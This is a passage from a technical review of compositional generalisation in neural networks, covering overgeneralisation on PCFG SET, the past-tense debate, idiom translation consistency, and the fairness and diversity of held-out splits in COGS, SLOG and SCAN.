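LSTMS2S behaved differently from the other models at the intermediate rates. It gradually stopped giving the rule-based output, but often replaced it with one that fitted neither the rule nor the exception. For example, given "reverse echo A B C", it might switch from C C B A to a third string instead of A B C C. By the end of training, it was much less accurate on the exceptions than on the data as a whole. It could learn exceptions when there were enough of them, as it did in the 0.5% condition, so its difficulty was learning them from a few dozen examples.

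Hupkes et al. describe learning the altered outputs as memorisation, but a model could instead learn the rule that "reverse echo" means "echo" and apply it to any string. "Went" has to be memorised because nothing about "go" predicts it, but the altered pairs are more like "sing" and "sang", which follow a pattern shared by a few other verbs. Testing the model on new inputs that contain the altered pairs would show whether it had learned the rule.

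The 0.5% condition is also relevant to chunking, the explanation Hupkes et al. gave for the low systematicity scores. The models learned a pair's meaning from about 200 examples, even though they could not have worked it out from the pair's two functions. A typical ordinary pair had about 3,500 examples, so the models could easily have learned many pairs as units, although this doesn't show that they did.

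### From the error to the rule

The argument from overgeneralisation to an internalised rule has three steps, and the first two are fairly secure.

First, the model can't have copied C C B A from its training data. The data never gives that output for "reverse echo A B C", and no argument string occurs twice, so the model can't have memorised it from another instruction on A B C.

The model must therefore have built the answer from what it learned about "reverse" and "echo" in other combinations. This counts against an extreme version of chunking, in which a learner has one rule for each pair of functions. Such a learner would have only the altered rule for "reverse echo", so it could never answer C C B A. The high peaks suggest that the models could use the functions separately, at least for part of training. This makes their frequent failures on the systematicity test surprising, since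 nothing in that test's training data contradicted the rules, although the two tests used different pairs and the peak measures each model when it followed the rules most, not at the end of training.

The last step is to say that the model has internalised the rule. This follows from the second step if it means only that the model treats new cases as the rule requires. It doesn't follow that the network contains a separate representation of the rule and applies it to each case, because a network can make the same errors without one.

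### The past-tense debate

Rumelhart and McClelland used 460 input units to represent the sounds of a verb and 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, with an adjustable connection from every input unit to every output unit. They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned these well. They then added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. For about the next 20 passes through the verbs, the network favoured forms like "gived" over the correct irregular forms it had favoured before, and then it gradually recovered.

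Regular and irregular verbs shared the same connections. Each regular verb strengthened the connections from verb sounds to "-ed", and for a time these outweighed the connections that produced "gave". Rumelhart and McClelland compared the result to a honeycomb. A rule can describe its shape, but the shape comes from balls of wax pressing against one another, and the wax contains no statement of the rule.

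Their opponents Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) accepted in *Overregularization* that the network had disproved the assumption that only an explicit rule could produce these errors. They objected that its training was unrealistic, because the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to 80% in one step. In the children whose vocabularies had been examined, the share stayed around 50% before, during and after the first errors.

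Their monograph, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances by 83 children. Overgeneralisation was rare, with a median rate of 2.5%, and did not increase with the proportion of regular verbs that children heard or used. The researchers proposed that children store irregular forms in memory and have a separate rule for "-ed". Remembering "went" blocks the rule, but when memory fails, the child says "goed". Maratsos, in *More overregularizations after all*, replied that overall rates would be low for most children even if they regarded "goed" as a genuine alternative to "went". Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) reviewed the debate after 25 years and found it unclear who had won.

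A more recent experiment weakens the objection about the sudden change in training. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, trained small networks to fit a sine curve with one stretch shifted upwards by 0.8. The shifted stretch was the exception, and the proportion of exceptions stayed the same throughout training. The learned shift first reached about 0.65, fell to 0.43 and then approached 0.8, while the fit to the rest of the curve kept improving. The drop was large when exceptions made up 2.5% of the examples and almost disappeared at 40%. It also depended on the shape of the curve, and one of the four curves tested produced almost no drop. A network can therefore learn an exception, partly lose it to a more common pattern and recover it without a sudden change in its data.

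Networks overextend irregular patterns too. Kirov and Cotterell (2018) point out in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* that the 1986 network often gave regular verbs irregular past tenses, such as "pang" for "ping". If overextending a pattern proved that a network had internalised a rule, this network would also have had a rule for turning "-ing" into "-ang".

This objection rules out the strong reading of "internalised", but it does not undermine the whole PCFG SET result. Frequency can explain why a network produces "-ed" instead of a rarer ending, and why it applies the usual meaning of "reverse" instead of an altered one. It cannot explain how the model reverses a string that was not in its training data, which requires a more general procedure.

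The comparison with children is also loose. The PCFG SET models gave the rule-based answers from the start, with no early period of getting the exceptions right. Their overgeneralisation peaked at 68% to 88%, far above the median of 2.5% in children's recorded speech, although a peak and a median measure different things.

McClelland and Patterson suggest a better way to tell the two accounts apart. A symbolic rule should appear suddenly and apply equally to every verb, whereas a network should learn gradually and be influenced by a verb's sound and meaning. On PCFG SET, one could check whether a model starts applying the usual rules to all strings and all four altered pairs at the same time. The average curves can't be used to check this, because they would look gradual even if the model switched abruptly on each exception at a different moment.

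### German plurals

Dankers, Langedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Generalising to German Plural Noun Classes*, looked for overgeneralisation in a natural language. German has several plural endings and no single dominant rule. In their data, 44.7% of nouns took "-(e)n", 26.3% took "-e", 16.9% had no ending, 5.4% took "-s" and 3.5% took "-er". The researchers trained recurrent networks on the spelling and grammatical gender of about 46,000 nouns.

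The networks gave the common endings to nouns that should have taken "-s" or "-er", mostly early in training, and rarely did the reverse. This resembles the PCFG SET result, but here the "rule" is just whichever ending is common among similar nouns. Similarity alone can predict most German plurals. In *Where Defaults Don't Help*, Nakisa and Hahn (1996) gave each noun the plural class of its most similar neighbour and were right for 72% of 24,640 nouns.

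Some linguists had argued that German speakers use the rare plural ending "-s" as a default for unusual words, and that networks could not do this because they favour common endings. The networks of Dankers and colleagues often added "-s" to invented words, as a default rule would, but partly because they had learned to associate the ending with short words. The invented words were short, as are German nouns that take "-s". When Dankers and colleagues lengthened real nouns by putting another noun in front, which normally leaves the plural ending unchanged, the networks used "-s" less often.

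Dankers and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict a noun's plural class from a network's internal state, then used them to shift that state towards the correct class. This corrected up to 43% of the wrong endings for "-(e)n" nouns, but only about 9% for "-s" nouns. The networks relied on gender and the last few letters, the same features that a recent rule-based model of German plurals uses. Their behaviour was therefore partly rule-like and partly a shortcut, and the researchers could not have distinguished the two from the errors alone.

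### Why a higher score is not simply better

A model that never learned any exceptions could get a perfect overgeneralisation score. Such a model would be like an adult who still says "goed", or a translator who renders every idiom word for word. Hupkes and colleagues accept this and say an ideal model should handle both rules and exceptions.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the exceptions quickly or may never have learned the rules well enough to apply them. The peak does not show how long the overgeneralisation lasted, so a model that applies the rule to most exceptions for one epoch can get the same score as one that does so permanently. The final accuracy on the exceptions is needed as well.

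How readily a model should give up a rule depends on what the exceptions are. Four odd outputs among tens of thousands of regular ones could be data errors that a learner should ignore. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed this problem mathematically in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*. In their model, most training labels follow a rule and the rest are random "facts" to memorise, which the learner cannot distinguish from noise. They found that the best training settings for learning the rule can worsen recall of the facts. In their experiments with images, deeper networks greatly reduced this conflict.

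Rare exceptions can also cause a disproportionate share of errors. In a study of Japanese past-tense verbs, *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), one irregular type made up less than 1% of the data but caused 30% to 43% of the networks' remaining errors.

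## Local and global composition in natural language

The only exceptions in PCFG SET are those that Hupkes and colleagues added. English has thousands of idioms, and even its ordinary words change meaning with context. Three of the four authors, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, later raised this as an objection to their own method in *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language*. They argue that SCAN and PCFG SET compose meanings as arithmetic does, without regard to context. A test on such data can't show how a network handles a language in which meaning often depends on context.

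Translating an English word can require context from beyond the smallest phrase around it, whereas arithmetic can be worked out locally. In "She hated bananas and she liked dates", a translator needs the first clause to guess that the dates are fruit. A strictly local translator would have to use the same translation of "dates" everywhere. Similarly, "kicked the bucket" usually means "died", but not in "the child kicked the bucket off the pavement". Sentences can also be ambiguous in scope. "Every human likes a cat" could mean that everybody likes the same cat or that each person likes a different one.

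Global composition handles these cases, especially if it also lets the surrounding sentence affect a phrase's meaning, as Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes allow. The paradox in their paper's title is that a phrase learned in one sentence may then be of little use in the next, although reusing phrases was the main attraction of compositionality.

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) takes the objection further by arguing that people can mostly agree on what a new sentence means in context without computing the meaning by applying rules to familiar words. On this view, a model that fails to turn English into the expected logical formulas may be interpreting the sentences much as people do. This is a problem for datasets like COGS, where somebody had to decide which formula an English sentence stands for, but not for PCFG SET, whose designers defined the meanings themselves.

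### From English to Dutch

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes adapted three of the five tests to English-to-Dutch translation, treating the Dutch sentence as the meaning of the English one. They trained Transformers of about 80 million parameters on ordinary, unedited text, using 69 million sentence pairs, an eighth of these (about 8.6 million) or about one million. For each amount of data, they trained five models with different starting weights.

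The test sentences were of three kinds. Synthetic sentences, such as "The poet criticises the king", came from ten simple templates. Semi-natural sentences were templates filled with longer phrases from real text. Natural sentences came from the same collection as the training data, so the models may have seen some of them before.

Sequence accuracy doesn't work here, because an English sentence has many correct Dutch translations. Automatic quality scores are not a safe substitute. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden, 2026) tested 21 scoring systems on literal and idiomatic translations, in nine languages, of English sentences with idioms. Most scored the literal version higher, and only three consistently scored the idiomatic one higher. Such scores would reward a model for translating too locally.

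Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes therefore measured consistency, meaning whether a model translates the same words in the same way when something else in the input changes. The original systematicity test removed pairs of functions from the training data. The new version removes nothing, and nobody knows which combinations the models had already seen. It tests whether a translation stays the same after an unrelated change, which is closer to testing localism.

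### Changing one noun

In the first experiment, they replaced a noun and checked whether the rest of the translation stayed the same, apart from the Dutch word for "the", which depends on the noun. In the second, they joined two sentences with "and", replaced either one noun in the first sentence or the whole first sentence, and compared the translations of the second sentence.

| What changed | Sentence compared | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million | 69 million |
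|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject noun | Synthetic | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Subject noun | Semi-natural | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Noun in first clause | Synthetic second clause | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Noun in first clause | Natural second clause | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Whole first clause | Synthetic second clause | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Whole first clause | Natural second clause | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

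Even with the most training data, changing one noun in the first clause altered the translation of a natural second clause 28% of the time. For example, when "the aunts criticise the king" became "the aunts criticise the father", the Dutch word for "definitely" moved within the translation of the second clause, which was about a man and a mayor. Translations of natural clauses are probably less consistent partly because the clauses are longer, and a change to any word counts as an inconsistency.

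For the substitutivity test, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes used twenty pairs of British and American words, such as "aubergine" and "eggplant". With the most training data, the models translated both words in a pair the same way in 85% of natural sentences, but the translation of the whole sentence stayed the same in only 63%. Swapping "doughnut" for "donut" could therefore change the translation of other words in the sentence.

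The least consistent pairs were among the rarest. "Flautist" and "flutist" each occur about a hundred times in the full training data, and swapping them in natural sentences left the translation unchanged only 9% of the time. In a sentence about a king eating a donut, "donut" sometimes became "ezel", the Dutch for "donkey". "Eggplant" sometimes became the Dutch for "egg" plus the Dutch for "plant", as one would expect from a translator that composes too locally.

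### Idioms

The overgeneralisation test used idioms as the exceptions. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes chose twenty idioms that occur at least 200 times in the training collection and usually have a non-literal Dutch translation there. They counted a translation as too literal if it contained a specific word that indicated a literal translation. For "by heart", this word was "hart", the Dutch for "heart", because the correct expression is "uit het hoofd", literally "from the head".

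Early in training, the models produced little except common Dutch words. They then translated the idioms word for word, and later began to learn the proper translations. The models trained on 69 million pairs reached an average peak of 0.68 across the twenty idioms in natural sentences and 0.79 in synthetic ones. In natural sentences, the peaks ranged from 0.11 for "come to terms with" to 1.0 for "at your fingertips".

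Models trained on less data still translated idioms more literally at the end of training. When the researchers surrounded each idiom with ten random words, the models translated nearly all the idioms literally, including "out of the blue", which they rarely got wrong in normal sentences. So the models used an idiom's special translation only where the context supported it, and had not simply stored the idiom as one long word.

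Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, used existing Transformers to translate some 37,000 sentences containing 1,482 fairly common idioms into seven European languages. Depending on the language, the models translated 76% to 82% of the figurative uses word for word, compared with 91% to 95% of the literal uses, so they distinguished the two only weakly. Some word-for-word translations are correct, since related languages share some idioms, and the researchers labelled the translations by keywords instead of judging their quality. Still, they had good reason to warn that methods for making translation more compositional could make it worse, and to recommend testing such methods on idioms.

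### Errors, rephrasings and ambiguities

The consistency scores do not show whether an inconsistent translation is wrong. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes therefore read 900 inconsistent pairs from each of the other two tests and classified the differences. For systematicity, the results were:

- 40% were errors in one of the two translations, such as "poets" turning into pots;
- 38% were rephrasings, such as two different Dutch words for "athlete";
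- 16% came from ambiguities in the English;
- 6% were differences in formatting, mostly commas.

Some test sentences were unexpectedly ambiguous. In "The friend wishes that the lawyers scream, and the victims …", the researchers meant the second clause to stand alone, but it can also be part of the wish. Dutch word order differs between the two readings, so a translator has to choose. The models sometimes used the word order for the second reading even where the English didn't allow it, which suggests that certain words triggered it. In the substitutivity test, only 24% of the differences between translations involved the synonyms themselves.

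The hand analysis also helps explain why models trained on more data were more consistent. Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes found this odd, because compositionality is supposed to help a learner manage with few examples. They reported that errors made up 59% of the systematicity differences for the models trained on the least data, 34% for the middle group and 27% for those trained on the most. One can combine these shares with the average inconsistency in the two-clause experiments, which was 48%, 34% and 30% respectively.

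| Training pairs | Inconsistent through error | Inconsistent for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% | 20% |
| 8.6 million | 12% | 23% |
| 69 million | 8% | 22% |

This estimate is rough, since one pair of translations can differ in several ways. But it suggests that the whole improvement came from fewer mistakes, while harmless variation stayed about the same. These models may therefore be better described as "more accurate" than as "more compositional". The idiom results fit this description, because the models trained on more data were less literal where a literal translation was wrong.

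### When an inconsistency is a fault

A translation is only a proxy for meaning, and Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes call this the proxy-to-meaning problem. Two Dutch sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word, so a model could interpret a clause the same way twice, translate it differently, and still fail their test.

This can also happen for a more mundane reason. The models search for the Dutch sentence they find most probable, so if two good translations are almost equally probable, a tiny change anywhere in the input can reverse their order. The output then changes completely, even though the probability of each translation has barely changed. Comparing these probabilities before and after the change would show how often this occurs. A human baseline would also help, since professional translators might not score 1.0 either.

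Even so, the rephrasings can be a problem. The researchers looked for reasons behind them, such as an American spelling leading to a less formal Dutch word, and found none. Variation without a reason makes a system unpredictable, and it can introduce errors. For example, one translation turned "the single largest" business into "the largest", while the other turned it into "the only largest". A model whose translation of a phrase depends on irrelevant context may also need more examples to learn that phrase.

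Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes want a model that composes locally by default and uses wider context when a phrase requires it, as people seem to do. Their own models did both, but often in the wrong places. The word "king" in one clause could change how the models arranged the next, and they translated "by heart" one word at a time. In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism, arguing that modern transformers put no real limit on how far context can shift a meaning.

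The default is hard to test in English because someone has to decide which contexts are relevant, and there is no list of them. In PCFG SET no context is ever relevant, which is why the artificial tests keep some of their value. Ambiguity or alternative wording can't explain a network's failure there, and a network that succeeds has shown that it can treat a phrase the same way wherever it occurs. The synthetic English sentences are nearly as controlled, and the translation models changed their output there too, though less often.

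The objection is therefore a stronger reason to be cautious about high scores on PCFG SET than to excuse low ones. A network with perfect scores on systematicity and localism might still translate every idiom word for word, because those tests don't penalise doing so.

### Context in newer models

Newer models handle some of these cases better. According to *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026), Campolungo and colleagues found in 2022 that conventional translation systems failed on 40% to 50% of sentences with highly ambiguous words, and Iyer and colleagues found a year later that very large language models got most of them right. Fang, Li and Cong report in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs* (2025) that most language models prefer the reading that follows word order, as people tend to. For "every human likes a cat", that reading allows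 each human to like a different cat.

Idioms remain difficult to translate. *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) examined 900 translations by nine systems. The best system, GPT-4, made errors in 28% of cases. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) found that a bias towards literal translation was still a dominant failure across language models, especially into languages with little training data. The bias extends beyond idioms but is shrinking. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) scored translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties on an index where higher means more literal. Human translators averaged 0.582, the closest current language model 0.594 and the most literal one 0.623.

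Testing for the balance that Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes ask for requires a different kind of dataset, one that uses the same idiom in both literal and figurative contexts. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024) built one in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*. They collected 2,066 sentences with 402 English idioms, kept each idiom's wording the same in both uses, and asked models to label each use as literal or figurative. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest Llama 3.1 model was right 88% of the time on both kinds, but it labelled every sentence correctly for only 60% of the idioms.

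Mi and colleagues take this drop as a sign that models struggle to use context. But there are about five sentences per idiom, and a model that is right 88% of the time and makes independent errors would get all five right for only about 54% of idioms. So the drop is no worse than we would expect from the individual errors. The equal accuracy on the two kinds is more informative, because it means this model had no general bias towards either reading.

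In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) wrote literal and figurative contexts for idioms in 18 languages and asked nine models to choose what each phrase meant from four answers. In Chinese, Japanese and Russian, the models showed a strong bias toward figurative readings, averaging 76% accuracy on figurative uses and 43% on literal ones. The gap was much wider for the two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

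| Model | Figurative uses | Literal uses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4% | 67.0% |

Given an idiom without context, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred the figurative meaning, and they often kept to it when the context called for the literal one. The Dutch translation models made the opposite mistake. The much older Mixtral had almost no preference for either meaning and did best on literal uses.

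Almheiri and colleagues wrote the test's literal answers to fit short dialogues and reused them for separate sentences, where they may not fit as well. This flaw can't explain much of the gap, since GPT-5.2's overall accuracy in these three languages was 67% on the dialogues and 65% on the sentences. The question could also lead readers to give the dictionary meaning, but native speakers answered the same questions and scored 99% on a Russian sample and 88% on a Japanese one. The best commercial models scored 65% in Russian and 71% in Japanese. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

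Choosing an answer is also easier in some ways than translating. In *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*, R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models and translation systems both tasks and found that the results differed. A model that recognises the figurative meaning may therefore still fail to produce it. This could explain why language models are too figurative in one kind of test and too literal in another.

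Such models seem to retain the literal reading of an idiom. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh et al. (2025) gave a small Llama model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which could continue with "old" (figurative) or "angry" (literal). Disabling attention at the idiom's words in one early layer made figurative continuations less likely and literal ones more likely. In the intact model, the early layers favoured the figurative reading, while a separate route carried the literal one through to the output. When a preceding sentence called for the literal reading, the early layers suppressed the figurative one.

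## What training data a fair test requires

Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes chose common idioms, so their translation models had some evidence of what each one meant. A held-out split, by contrast, deliberately removes evidence from the training data. A network that fails on the held-out examples may have missed a rule that can be learned from the training examples, or there may be too few training examples for any learner to find the rule.

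### A learner that only looks things up

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, proposed a way to tell whether a training set is fair. They imagined a simple learner that receives the structure of every training problem and the correct value of every part. For each function, it records in a table which output went with which arguments. It solves a new problem by looking up each step, starting with the smallest parts. If an entry it needs is missing, it gives no answer rather than guessing. A training set is fair if this learner can solve the whole task after training on it.

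Their example is a tiny logical language with eight sentences. T and F stand for true and false, ¬ reverses a truth value, ε leaves it unchanged, and A ⇒ B ("if A then B") is false only when A is true and B is false. The training set contains four of the sentences:

- T ⇒ εF
- T ⇒ ¬F
- F ⇒ ¬T
- F ⇒ εT

The learner can solve T ⇒ ¬T without having seen it. It has learned from F ⇒ ¬T that ¬T is false, and from T ⇒ εF that ⇒ gives "false" for a true first argument and a false second one. Its table for ⇒ contains only truth values, so the false argument can come from either ¬T or εF.

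Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger fair task, in which networks had to classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. During training, the networks also received the answers for the parts of each sentence pair, as the lookup learner does. Four standard designs scored between 47% and 54%. Two designs that combined both sentences along a single tree scored 80% and 90%. The data were sufficient, so the failures must have come from the networks or the way they were trained.

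### Is "swap repeat" a fair test?

Taken literally, the condition makes all of PCFG SET unfair. Its functions pass strings to one another, and no argument string occurs twice, so a table of the strings "reverse" has already been applied to doesn't help with the next string. The lookup learner would do as badly on the ordinary test as on the held-out pairs. PCFG SET also gives only the final output of each instruction, not the values of its parts.

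A more useful version of the condition disregards which symbols a string contains, since the functions work the same way on any symbols. In "swap repeat A B C", "swap" receives a string of six symbols whose second half repeats the first. The split holds out the pair "swap repeat", but training can still include "swap copy repeat A B C", where "copy" separates the two functions and passes the string on unchanged. Training can also include "swap append A B C , D E F", which gives "swap" a different string of six symbols. The training data can therefore show everything that the held-out pair requires, so the test is fair in this relaxed sense.

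Later systems reached near-perfect scores on this split, which supports this claim. Their success also shows that the literal condition is stricter than necessary, because the lookup learner would fail with the same data.

Some of the other tests are less fair by the same standard. In the harder synonym condition, "swap_syn" acted only on strings of up to five symbols in training. No training example showed what it does to six, so a model had to infer this from its resemblance to "swap". In the productivity test, a model has to assume that "reverse" works the same way at lengths it has never seen, which is reasonable but goes beyond the data.

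### Old words and old phrases in new places

The main dispute over fairness concerns COGS, a dataset that pairs English sentences with logical formulas. Kim and Linzen (2020) generated the sentences from a grammar. In the formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake", x₁ is a hedgehog, x₄ is a cake, and x₂ is an eating event, with x₁ as the eater and x₄ as the thing eaten. The subscripts give each word's position in the sentence, counting from zero.

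COGS has 21 held-out cases with 1,000 test sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, meaning a familiar word appears in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three are structural, meaning a familiar kind of phrase appears in a new position or is nested more deeply than before. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and the test includes sentences where they are subjects, such as "The cake on the table burned".

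The original networks scored 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but 16% to 35% on the held-out ones, and they did worse on the structural cases than on the lexical ones. According to *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025), a Transformer that Lake and Baroni trained in 2023 scored over 99% on the lexical cases but 0% on the structural ones.

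SLOG, which Li, Donatelli and colleagues published in 2023, adds questions and relative clauses to COGS and focuses on structure. Its training data include questions like "What did Emma eat?", and its test includes "What did Emma give to the cat?", where the verb takes an extra argument.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, explain how the fairness condition applies. The formulas for "the hedgehog" and "the baby" have the same form, so a learner that has seen other simple noun phrases as objects has all it needs. The formula for "the cake on the table" has a different form because it contains two things and a relation between them, and no training sentence has a subject of that form. All three structural cases in COGS are unfair in this sense.

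Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts went further in 2025, arguing that the "cake on the table" case is not well posed. Moisio and colleagues report three kinds of evidence that the three gave. Giving the test word a different distribution from other words of its class made a lexical case harder. Adding some of the test sentences to the training data made the structural case easier. Pretrained language models, whose pretraining data included subjects like "the cake on the table", did well on the case.

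Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that these structural cases are harder than these lexical ones. They also point out that Geiger's group defined a property *sufficient* for fairness but then called it a minimal requirement, which would make it necessary. If it were necessary, it would never be fair to expect a model to use a structure in a new role. Yet people easily understand a sentence whose subject is a long clause, even if they have probably never met a subject with exactly that structure.

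The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because English speakers have heard many complicated subjects and a learner with only the COGS training data has not. Some English noun phrases are restricted to certain roles. For example, "me" can be an object but not the subject of "burned". The training sentences that contain "the cake on the plate" don't show whether it behaves like "the cake" or like "me". Kim and Linzen point out that children probably don't hear modified phrases in every position either, but learn a general rule anyway. Presumably they rely on what they know about other noun phrases.

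Two recent papers show that the training data a fair test requires depends on what the learner treats as equivalent. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) checks which COGS test sentences the training data would license under different abstractions, without training a model. Treating argument roles as interchangeable covered at least 99.8% of the sentences that shift an argument to a new position. Structural abstraction alone was not enough for words like "shark", which appear in training only in isolation, and a learner would also need word classes. The parser in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) scored 100% on all 18 lexical cases and 0% on "the cake on the table". Its training data contained no example of attaching such a phrase to the left of the verb, which made the case impossible for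 that parser.

The Transformer architecture seems able to handle the structural cases, but models have difficulty learning them. *Exploring Compositional Generalization* argues this using RASP, a programming language that imitates a Transformer's operations.

### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues think the training data has too little type diversity, meaning the number of different constructions of one grammatical type that appear in it. "A cat" and "the mice" are the same construction, while "a cat on a mat" is another. Each new word also counts as a construction of its type, so one can compare words and structures on the same scale. COGS has between about 20 and 400 words of each lexical type but only three noun-phrase constructions. They argue that this difference is why lexical cases have seemed so much easier.

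To test the idea, they added new kinds of noun phrase to COGS, but never a prepositional phrase inside a subject. They trained Transformers on each version with 12 random seeds.

| Training data, each row adding to the one above | Accuracy on "the cake on the table" case |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, with prepositional phrases only in objects | 1.7% |
| Participles in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
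| Participles in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| Other verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial noun-phrase constructions | 92.4% |

The first row already includes 60% more sentences of the original kinds. These made practically no difference, so the later gains don't come from the amount of data. The verb tenses served as a check because they don't make the noun phrases more varied. Their four-point gain is well within the variation between seeds.

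Participles in *objects* helped, even though the test is about subjects. They show that phrases with participles can appear where phrases with prepositions do. If phrases with participles can also be subjects, phrases with prepositions probably can too. Each construction that appears in both roles makes it less likely that "the cake on the plate" can only be an object, like "me".

Moisio and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on SCAN, the dataset of movement commands. They held out the verb "jump", the phrase pattern "opposite", and a new pattern for repeating and reordering three phrases, so that each appeared in training only in its simplest form. They then added up to 90 invented verbs, up to 90 phrase patterns and up to 16 ordering patterns in different combinations. This gave 120 training sets of similar size, and they trained 14 models on each, 1,680 in all.

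At every level, accuracy rose from about 0–3% to between 60% and 90% as the training data included more constructions of the same type as the held-out one. This relationship was similar for the verb and the two structures. Including more constructions of other types had mixed effects. With 90 added verbs, increasing the number of added phrase patterns from 0 to 90 lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because each construction then had fewer examples.

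On SLOG, average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of the more varied noun phrases, although changes to the format of the formulas also contributed. The gains were uneven. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 80% on one kind of nested relative clause, but only from 0% to 1.8% on subjects containing a relative clause.

These results are good evidence against treating the early COGS failures as a limit of Transformers. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that enough diversity would produce perfect or human-level generalisation. Accuracy usually levelled off below 100%, each experiment used one set of training settings, and scores varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of up to 18 points in the COGS experiment. The researchers consider it plausible that structures are no harder than words in real text, but didn't test this.

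The experiments also leave some doubt about whether accuracy depends on the number of added constructions or on their similarity to the held-out one. In the COGS experiment, the last rise in accuracy, from 73.3% to 92.4%, came from adding phrases such as "the dog a2 a deck". The invented word "a2" stands between two nouns, as "on" does, and its formula differs from a preposition's only in the name of the relation. On SCAN, accuracy on "opposite" stopped rising after 60 added patterns, and Moisio and colleagues suggest that this may be because the later patterns were mostly longer and less similar to "opposite". Comparing the effect of adding similar constructions with that of adding the same number of dissimilar ones would help separate the two explanations.

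PCFG SET has only ten functions, so the hypothesis applies to it too. If the hypothesis is right, adding string functions while keeping the total number of examples constant should improve accuracy on "swap repeat".

### Measuring the distance between training and test data

Type diversity conflicts with an earlier attempt to measure how demanding a split is. Google's *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2020), a post about a paper by Keysers and colleagues, notes that researchers had several kinds of held-out split and no clear way to decide which was the better measure of compositionality. Keysers and colleagues proposed to compare two distributions. Atoms are the basic elements of the data, such as words, and compounds are combinations of atoms. If p_k is the share of item k in the training data and q_k its share in the test data, the divergence is

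D = 1 − Σ p_k^α · q_k^(1−α),

with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The small α for compounds means that it matters more whether a compound occurs in training than how often. A good test of composition should have low atom divergence and high compound divergence, so that the parts are familiar but the combinations are new.

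Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on their dataset of questions and database queries fell sharply as compound divergence rose. They concluded that this measure captured the core difficulty of compositional generalisation for these networks. Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy on the SCAN variants instead rose with compound divergence, with correlations of 0.94 for the new verb, 0.96 for the phrase pattern and 0.89 for the ordering pattern.

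For example, suppose a test set contains two compounds in equal numbers. If the training data contain the same two in the same proportions, the compound divergence is 0. If the training data are instead spread evenly over those two compounds and eight others, the divergence rises to about 0.15, although the extra compounds may help a learner to find the general rule. Divergence therefore rises both when researchers remove compounds that are in the test and when they add compounds that aren't.

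Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure. That seems right, but it doesn't overturn the original finding. Keysers and colleagues designed the measure for splits with low atom divergence, and the new verbs and patterns in the SCAN variants raise atom divergence as well.

### Surface details

Other properties that have little to do with composition can change the scores. Bastings and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an action in a SCAN output depends very little on the actions before it, unlike a word in a translation. A simple model can therefore do well without composing in any interesting way. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues showed in 2022 that SCAN can also make models look worse than they are. When they added more verbs to the training data, Transformers became almost perfect on the "jump" split. The new verbs don't reveal any part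 of the answer, unlike the composed "jump" commands that Lake and Baroni had added.

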